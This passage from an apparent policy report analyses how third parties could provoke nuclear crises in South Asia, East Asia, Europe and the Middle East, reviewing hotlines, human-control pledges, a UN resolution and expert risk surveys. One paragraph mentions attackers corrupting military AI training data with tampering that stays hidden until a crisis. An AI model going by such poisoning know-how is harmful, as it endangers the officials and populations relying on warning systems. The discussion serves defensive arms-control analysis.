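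The Indian and Pakistani armies' directors-general of military operations have had a hotline since 1971, and their staffs normally use it every week. India apparently did not use it in March 2022 to explain the missile it had fired by accident, although a call could have reached Pakistan within minutes. In late April 2025 the two sides used the line to discuss firing in Kashmir. After India's first strikes on 7 May, the Indian director-general, Rajiv Ghai, tried to explain them to his counterpart. By Ghai's account, Pakistan brusquely rebuffed him and said a severe response was inevitable. Three days later, four hours passed between Pakistan's first attempt to call and the conversation that led to the ceasefire.

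The hotline therefore helped end the fighting but did not prevent it. India had expelled Pakistan's military attachés in April and recalled its own, which left officers with fewer ways to check a suspicious report.

Under the 2005 agreement, each country gives at least three days' notice before it tests a surface-to-surface ballistic missile. Officers who see the launch can then tell a scheduled test from an attack. The agreement does not cover cruise missiles such as the BrahMos, and neither country can give notice of an accidental launch.

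The 2007 agreement requires India and Pakistan to tell each other immediately about any accident involving their own nuclear weapons that could cause fallout or a nuclear war. The missile India accidentally launched in 2022 carried no nuclear warhead, so India could argue that it had no duty to call, but Pakistani officers could not tell what the missile carried. A better rule would require a call about any weapons accident that the other side might mistake for an attack, whether or not the weapon is nuclear.

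### China, India and the missing three-way channel

China and India's agreements mostly cover how their troops should behave near the border. A 1996 agreement forbids them to fire guns or set off explosives within two kilometres of the de facto border, which is why the soldiers at Galwan in 2020 fought with clubs and stones. Local commanders also have hotlines at several points along the border. If a forged video showed a Chinese attack on an Indian post, the commanders could quickly expose it by asking each other what had happened.

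China and India have no comparable arrangements for their nuclear forces. They have no agreement to notify each other of missile tests, and China has long avoided formal nuclear talks with India, partly because the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state. There is also no three-way nuclear channel between China, India and Pakistan.

A false report involving two states can alarm a third. Suppose a forged warning about China led India to disperse its missiles, and Pakistan saw them move. India could tell Pakistan on the hotline that the missiles were meant for China, but Pakistan could not check this with China and India together. China's account might reach Pakistan hours later or differ from India's.

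### Hotlines in East Asia

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and a telephone link between their defence ministries since 2008. Their armed forces also hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. China has repeatedly suspended contact to protest against American policy. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China cancelled several sets of military talks. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to resume them. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

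Contact is therefore least reliable during disputes over Taiwan, when a false signal would do the most damage. An outsider who wanted a deception to last would have good reason to act then.

Baptista and Chen also report that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. They cite Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, "which may take days if not longer". A delay of days would make a hotline useless against a false missile warning, but would matter less after a cyber intrusion if the victim was willing to wait.

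At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Freeman's objection still applies, because a new line helps only if the person who answers has permission to speak.

North Korea stopped answering South Korea's calls on the liaison and military lines in April 2023 and was still not answering them in 2025. But it sometimes uses a telephone at Panmunjom, on the border, to contact the American-led United Nations Command. The two Koreas have also abandoned a 2018 military agreement that set up no-fly zones and buffer areas along the border. If a civilian flew a drone into the North, South Korea would have to explain it in public or through the UN Command, and North Korea would have little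 reason to believe the explanation.

China cut its official line to Taiwan's government in 2016. It opened a defence hotline with Japan in 2023, but the two countries still quarrelled publicly over fighter radars in December 2025.

### Promises of human control

In Peru on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, treats the statement as evidence of a growing international consensus.

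Presidents Trump and Xi extended the principle when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without one. This covers conventional weapons and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. But "involved" is weaker than "in control", and Bessent did not define a major operation, so a drone flight or a cyber intrusion might be too small to count and still set off a crisis.

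In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The nuclear part of the promise requires little of China. According to AI Frontiers, China's "Chairman Responsibility System" allows only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi himself, to order a nuclear launch. An outsider who wanted to cause a launch would therefore have to influence what Xi and his advisers believe.

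### The UN vote on AI in nuclear command

Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico proposed the first UN resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. No nuclear-armed state voted for it.

| State | Vote | Reason or related position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Objections similar to those of the other nuclear-weapon states |
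| India | Abstained | Separately supports human judgement in nuclear decisions |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text ignored risks outside nuclear command, and differences in how states run and disclose their systems |
| United States | Against | The text did not reflect the possible benefits of AI |
| North Korea | Against | Its 2022 law provides for automatic retaliation |

The reasons for the Chinese, Pakistani and American votes come from *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore. Russia also voted against the resolution, and argued that the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the subject among themselves first. India set out its position in a 2026 statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. Ballawar's *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* (2026) finds that the statement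 and the resolution both put human judgement at the centre of nuclear decisions.

The votes therefore don't reliably show whether a government wants machines to launch nuclear weapons. China and the United States had endorsed human control a year earlier, and the resolution took note of their statement. They objected to the wording, and perhaps to letting states without nuclear weapons write the rules. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from the Indian think tank ORF, also describes the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as a limit on what the resolution can achieve.

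The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI, and urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they will ensure it. The preamble warns of intrusion and of "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which describes fairly well what a third party would try to cause. But the operative paragraphs propose no specific protection against such distortions. Pakistan's complaint that the resolution overlooked risks outside nuclear command is reasonable here, because most routes to catalytic escalation start with a border clash, a forged report or a drone.

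The resolution is not binding, but it put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the session that began in September 2026. At a conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine of those states boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

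### Why a human in control can still be deceived

A rule requiring a human to give the launch order prevents a machine from launching a missile because of a faulty reading, but the instigator of a catalytic plot usually wants a human to give that order.

Human control helps if the person can check the warning against a source the deceiver has not tampered with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system accepts 10 of every 100 false signals. An officer in control might catch eight of those 10 by comparing them with a separate radar, but only one by looking at the system's own display.

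AI can weaken human checks on false alarms. RSIS notes that an attacker could corrupt a system's training data, and that the tampering might stay hidden until a crisis. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, argues that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had time to doubt a single alarm in 1983, whereas an officer today might face dozens of high-confidence alerts at once.

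Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), noting that governments have no agreed definitions and no way to hold one another to account. He suggests that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. A firebreak would stop a system from escalating by itself, but a misled president could still give an order.

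Kimball also wants governments to give up plans for prompt nuclear retaliation. This would do more to prevent a launch by someone who has been deceived, because officials would have time to find the error before anyone fired. It would also be harder to achieve, since China is building the ability to launch before an attack lands, and a state that fears losing its missiles will not want to wait.

### The US–Chinese expert plan

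Melanie Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang's joint plan, published in September 2026, addresses several steps of the chain. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or its most important infrastructure. Jiang wants a ban on AI that decides by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, as well as protection for energy, finance and health care. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents.

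The bans would reduce the number of dangerous signals that the two governments create, but they would not bind militant groups, criminals or third states. They could still help with attribution, because a government that believed its rival was complying would have reason to suspect someone else of an attack. But neither side could easily verify the other's compliance, because satellites cannot count software and a state would not open its cyber forces to foreign inspectors.

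Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Without one, both countries could use the term even if one required an officer to examine the evidence and the other required only a click.

The hotline would address misattribution and the counter-reply. According to Baptista and Chen, a government could use it to explain that its AI had acted by mistake or without orders, or that officials were still looking for the cause. A guilty government could say the same, so the caller would need to offer something the other side could check, such as the affected software's activity records or an immediate halt to the operation. Sharing the records might reveal how the caller's systems work, so officers would have to agree in advance on what they could release.

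Baptista and Chen reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the plan by mid-September, but the summit later that month produced a promise of an AI incident channel. They also found that China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear arms control, while the United States divides the work among several agencies. A Chinese official who needed an answer within an hour might therefore not know which American office to call.

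An agreement could also set out how autonomous craft should behave when they meet. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement along these lines, modeled on the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. If both sides' drones followed known rules, a craft that broke them would stand out as faulty, hacked or sent by a third party. However, a third party could study the rules and have a craft follow them until the last moment.

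### Proposals for India and Pakistan

Khan thinks India and Pakistan can reduce the danger without a broad arms control treaty. She proposes that they reaffirm that humans will decide on any nuclear launch, and that they set up a separate channel for drone incidents. Officers would use this channel to explain which craft had crossed the border, what their systems had fired at and whether someone had faked a signal.

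Such a channel could stop one stray drone from causing a crisis. It would be much less useful in a conflict like that of May 2025, when several hundred drones crossed the border and Pakistan denied sending any. Officers could not discuss every drone, and a government that had denied sending its own would have trouble convincing anyone that a particular one belonged to militants. An officer who admitted that a false signal had fooled a radar would also reveal a weakness. The two sides would therefore need to build trust in the channel during peacetime, by promptly and truthfully reporting small incidents that neither had much reason to hide.

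Khan's "pause-and-verify" rule would require an automated air-defence system to get a second confirmation before expanding its set of targets when an alert is ambiguous. The rule applies inside each military, and it would slow a hurried reply without requiring either country to trust the other. However, a ground radar may detect a low-flying BrahMos only 50 seconds before it arrives, so a 30-second pause would use up most of the warning. Commanders could require the pause for slow drones, where they have minutes, and exempt fast missiles, but a third party that could imitate a fast missile would then avoid the check.

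She also suggests an informal understanding that neither country will carry out cyber operations against systems close to nuclear command. If a warning network failed during a crisis, officials who trusted the understanding would be slower to assume that a nuclear strike had begun. The two governments would have to agree, at least roughly, on which systems it covered, but neither wants to reveal the layout of its command network to the other.

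SIPRI's South Asian volume, edited by Topychkanov, considers both bilateral and trilateral formats for such measures. A bilateral format is easier to start because India and Pakistan already have a hotline and regularly exchange lists. They could add cruise missiles to their 2005 agreement and AI-related accidents to their 2007 agreement without creating a new institution. But India will not accept limits on systems it also needs against China, and India and Pakistan cannot correct a false report about China if China does not take part.

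A trilateral format would suit the problem better but is much less likely. China would have to discuss nuclear matters with India, which it has avoided, and India might face two countries that share equipment and perhaps intelligence. The three could begin with a narrower task, such as telling one another at the same time about missile tests and false reports that concern them all. That would not require China to recognise India's nuclear status or any of the three to reveal where its weapons are.

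## How Asia compares with Europe and the Middle East

Short missile flight times and unequal access to AI also exist outside Asia. A Russian missile fired from Kaliningrad could reach Warsaw in about six minutes, and Israel and the United States have far better AI than Iran. Calling South and East Asia the most likely places for catalytic escalation means ranking them above Europe and the Middle East, where nuclear-armed states have recently been at war.

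Regions can be ranked by how easily a third party could start a crisis there or by how likely a crisis would be to turn nuclear. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, the Harvard nuclear specialist Bunn (2026) divides the path to nuclear war into three steps, from peace to crisis, from crisis to conflict, and from conflict to nuclear use. A third party has the most influence over the first step. The last step depends mainly on the opponents' weapons and on how close either side is to defeat.

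### Stray drones and sabotage in Europe

Ukraine is a third party in the confrontation between Russia and NATO, and its weapons sometimes end up in NATO countries. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, said that Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times on 12 days between March and November 2026, and that six came down in the country (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). One drone hit a power plant's chimney, and a Romanian air-defence aircraft destroyed another.

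Estonian officials know who launched the drones but often not why they crossed the border. Ukraine says it did not deliberately route them through Estonia, and there is no evidence in the wreckage that it did. Herem believes Ukraine because it sent thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets and only 39 strayed. Ukraine is responsible if its crews set a route wrongly, but Russia is responsible if its jamming diverted the drone. Russia might also suspect that Estonia had let Ukraine use Estonian airspace, and treat Estonia as a participant in the war.

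Many drones fly too low for reliable tracking. Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and officials do not know when a drone found wrecked in August entered the country. Cole (2026) reports in *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets* that a drone briefly crossed into Latvia on 27 November, and that the interceptor drone Latvia launched did not identify where the intruding drone came from.

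None of these incidents led to fighting between Russia and NATO. On 1 September, Estonia detected about a dozen drones near its border, and one turned towards the city of Narva. Estonia activated its air defences and Turkish jets took off, but the drone turned back and nobody fired, according to Myronyshena (2026) in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*. On 11 November, at least four drones entered the Baltic states, and people were warned to seek shelter in places including Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000, according to Sytas and Golubkova (2026) in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*. Repeated false alarms may teach officers to stay calm, but they could also lead them to dismiss a real attack.

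A more dangerous mistake occurred in November 2022, when a missile killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów during a Russian bombardment of Ukraine. Early news reports, citing an American intelligence official, blamed Russia. Within about a day, Polish and NATO leaders said it was probably a Ukrainian air-defence missile. This was almost the sequence Kobe described. A third party's weapon hit one side and suspicion fell on the other, but Poland waited for the evidence and nobody retaliated.

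Sabotage can take much longer to trace. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, many Western commentators suspected Russia. German investigators later pursued Ukrainian suspects, and Ukraine's government denied involvement. In September 2025, unidentified drones closed Copenhagen airport for several hours. Danish officials suspected a hostile state but did not publicly prove which one. Governments had time to investigate both cases because no missile was in flight.

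Short flight times put less pressure on NATO than on India or Pakistan. Kaliningrad is about 280 km from Warsaw, and Russia's Iskander missiles can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. But NATO and Russia both have missile submarines that could survive an attack, so they can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real. Fear of losing their leaders or command systems might still push them to act.

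The strongest evidence that a European war could turn nuclear involves a possible military defeat rather than deception. In autumn 2022, US intelligence agencies reportedly estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if it faced a particular setback. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), citing the journalist Bob Woodward, describes the setback as the encirclement of Russian troops in Kherson, while Bunn describes it as a threat to Crimea. Russia withdrew from Kherson that November and did not use nuclear weapons. A third party could increase the danger just by helping to cause such a defeat, as the war game about Taiwan also suggested.

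### One nuclear-armed state in the Middle East

Israel is the only nuclear-armed state in the Middle East. Iran has no known nuclear weapons, although American and Israeli efforts to destroy its nuclear facilities and make it negotiate away its programme had not succeeded by the second half of 2026, according to Perry World House. A third party could help bring about an Israeli nuclear strike on Iran, but for both sides to use nuclear weapons, an outside nuclear power would have to join in.

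A local war in the Middle East has already drawn in an outside power, the United States. Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and nine days later American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites. Neither Russia nor China fought for Iran, so the war never set two nuclear-armed states against each other. The 2026 war came closer to involving China when American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of the false AI-generated report.

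Pakistan's 2025 defence agreement with Saudi Arabia could also draw it into a Gulf war, although the two governments have not made clear whether the agreement covers nuclear weapons. In 2016, a fake story about Israel led a Pakistani minister to issue a nuclear warning. But Pakistan already faces India and has little reason to risk a second nuclear confrontation.

The Middle East has many armed groups that could instigate a war. In September 2019, drones and missiles struck Saudi oil facilities at Abqaiq and Khurais. Yemen's Houthi movement claimed the attack, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran. Neither country struck Iran in response.

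A missile would take about 10 minutes to reach Tel Aviv from western Iran and 12 from Tehran, compared with five to eight minutes for much of South Asia by the same formula. Israel and Iran have no official hotline and pass messages through other governments.

### Scoring the four regions

The table scores each region from 1 to 3 on six criteria, with 3 for the conditions that would most help a third party. The scores are rough judgements, even where the information behind them is solid.

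| Criterion | China, India and Pakistan | East Asia | Russia and NATO | Middle East | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed rivals within ten minutes' flight | 3: India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed | 2: the two Koreas, with US forces in range | 2: Russian missiles near Poland | 1: Iran and Israel, at or just over the limit | Data |
| AI gap | 3: China far ahead of India; Pakistan relies on suppliers | 3: United States far ahead of North Korea, and ahead of China | 2: United States ahead, but Russia has extensive battlefield experience | 3: Israel and the United States far ahead of Iran | Judgement, with some data |
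| Third parties with motive and means | 3: militants have set off most crises | 1: mostly cautious governments | 2: Ukraine and covert saboteurs | 3: militias, and allies of both sides | Judgement |
| Frequency of armed crises | 2: six between India and Pakistan since 1998 | 1: few recent exchanges of fire | 2: frequent incursions, no direct war | 3: Israel and Iran have fought repeatedly since 2024 | Data |
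| Lack of working crisis channels | 2: good India–Pakistan hotline, none for all three | 2: lines exist but often go unanswered | 1: long-standing US–Russian lines | 3: no official Israel–Iran hotline | Data and judgement |
| Difficulty of attributing attacks independently | 3: Pakistan leans on Chinese equipment and data | 2: strong for US allies, weak for North Korea | 2: strong for missiles, weak for low drones | 2: strong for Israel, weaker for Iran | Judgement |

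The distances and most of the clashes are matters of fact, although analysts must decide which clashes count as crises. Analysts can confirm that a hotline exists, but not whether anyone will answer it in the next emergency. The AI scores are much less certain, because figures on computing power do not show how well any army uses AI.

Different ideas about deterrence may also matter more than a gap in AI capabilities. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia's idea of deterrence relies more on coercion, ambiguity and early escalation than the Western one does. An AI system that follows one side's assumptions could misread the other side's signals even if both sides' systems were equally advanced. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and does not show that Russia uses AI in this way. If the argument is right, equalising AI capabilities in Europe would leave much of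 the danger in place.

The ranking depends heavily on the choice of criteria:

| Criteria that count | China, India and Pakistan | East Asia | Russia and NATO | Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six, equally (out of 18) | 16 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Flight time and AI gap only (out of 6) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Third parties, crises and attribution only (out of 9) | 8 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Crises and channels only (out of 6) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

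The two Asian regions take the top two places only when the ranking counts just flight time and the AI gap. East Asia ranks last on third parties, crises and attribution, because its governments have more to lose from a war than militants do. The other Asian region, made up of China, India and Pakistan, ranks first or joint first in three of the table's four rows. But if Pakistan could identify attackers slightly better than the table assumes, that region would only tie with the Middle East on all six criteria.

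Flight time and the AI gap may not deserve most of the weight. A short flight time matters most if a state is ready to launch on warning. The AI gap is large in all four regions, so it hardly separates them. Crisis channels may deserve more weight. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the median nuclear expert thought that a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 25%. The median expert would not change the risk estimate if missile submarines became easier to detect, which is one way AI could upset deterrence. The survey had no questions about third parties in particular, so it gives only indirect support for these weights.

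These scores measure how easily a third party could start a crisis. If the regions were ranked by how likely a crisis is to lead to a nuclear exchange, the Middle East would come last, because only one state there could use nuclear weapons. In South Asia, both India and Pakistan could use them, and in Europe, Russia and three NATO members could. East Asia has two obvious nuclear pairs, the United States with China and the United States with North Korea, so a war there could turn nuclear despite the region's low score for starting crises.

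### Published expert rankings

The survey by Williams and colleagues offers the most direct comparison of regional nuclear risks. It covered 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. They estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045, and how likely each of several rivalries was to be the main cause. The median estimate of the overall chance was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

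Participants ranked Russia and NATO as the most likely cause but spread the risk fairly evenly. Experts also chose one rivalry to consider in more detail. The median estimate from experts who had not chosen a given rivalry was 20% for Russia and NATO, 20% for Korea, 15% for India and Pakistan, and 10% for China and the United States. Those who chose Korea rated it at 28%, and it was the only rivalry for which the difference between the two groups was statistically significant.

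The ranking also depends on how the survey grouped possible conflicts. It counted Korea and the US–China rivalry separately. Their medians add up to about 30%, more than for Russia and NATO, so a single East Asia category could have ranked first, though adding medians gives only a rough estimate. The survey had no category for China and India, so a war between them would have counted as "other".

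The experts' estimates for particular conflicts help separate the chance of a war from the chance that it turns nuclear. Each conflict in the table had to cause at least 500 deaths to count, except for an invasion of Taiwan.

| Conflict before 2030 | Chance, median expert | Change in catastrophe risk | Chance, median superforecaster | Change in catastrophe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times | 19% | 1.9 times |
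| India and Pakistan | 20% | 1.4 times | 6.5% | None |
| Russia and a NATO member other than the United States | 10% | 3 times | 5.5% | 1.9 times |
| North and South Korea | 8% | 1.6 times | 3.3% | 1.4 times |

Experts thus considered a war between India and Pakistan twice as likely as one between Russia and a European NATO member or Canada, but thought it would raise the risk of a nuclear catastrophe much less. Applied to the overall estimate of 5%, their answers imply a 7% risk of catastrophe after an India–Pakistan conflict, 11.5% after an invasion of Taiwan and 15% after a Russian clash with NATO. The lower figure for South Asia does not mean that nuclear weapons would be less likely to be used there, because the survey counted only catastrophes with more than 10 million deaths, and a few nuclear explosions on a battlefield might kill far fewer people. Experts who already expected India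 and Pakistan to fight would also have less reason to raise their estimates when a war began.

The experts gave a 1.3% chance, and the superforecasters a 0.1% chance, that by 2030 a state would set off a nuclear weapon because it wrongly believed it was under attack. Either a false signal from a third party or a technical fault could cause such a launch. The survey came out before the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025 and the later wars with Iran. It included about as many experts from South Asia as from the United States, but very few from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

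Respondents to a later survey put more emphasis on Taiwan. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 447 strategists and forecasters in November and December 2025. More than 40% expected a world war within ten years. Of those who did, 43% thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea, 25% in Eastern Europe and 13% in the Middle East. Respondents from the Global South, more than half of them from Latin America and the Caribbean, were more likely than others to name the Middle East (35% compared with 8%).

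Their answers about nuclear use produced a different order. Of all respondents, only 22% expected anyone to use nuclear weapons within ten years; 15% named Russia, the most common choice, followed by North Korea at 10%, and 5% named Israel. Yet only one respondent thought a world war would start in Korea. The sample was also heavily American. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) lists 231 US citizens but only four Indians, two Pakistanis, two Japanese and one Chinese.

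Stares's *Conflicts to Watch in 2026* uses a survey to rank conflicts by their likelihood and by how much they would harm American interests. The Council on Foreign Relations sent the survey to about 15,000 people in November 2025, and about 620 replied. A Taiwan crisis, clashes between Russia and NATO, war between Iran and Israel, and a confrontation over North Korean nuclear tests were all in the top tier. Renewed fighting between India and Pakistan was in the second tier, although respondents placed all five in the same band of likelihood, roughly an even chance. It ranked lower because it would affect the United States less, so the ranking does not measure the danger to people in South Asia.

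The Carnegie Endowment tried to compare nuclear escalation risks more directly. At three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and forecasters estimated how far hypothetical US crises with North Korea, Russia and China would escalate. They disagreed so much that no difference between the rivalries came close to statistical significance. For one scenario involving China, their estimates of the probability of all-out nuclear war varied by 20 orders of magnitude. The workshops did not cover South Asia or the Middle East.

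The estimates agreed much more closely on how early a government might put its nuclear forces on alert. If the American opponent did so, the average estimate in each workshop implied a 40–45% chance that fewer than 100 people had died by then. A third party might therefore need to cause only a small clash to trigger a nuclear alert.
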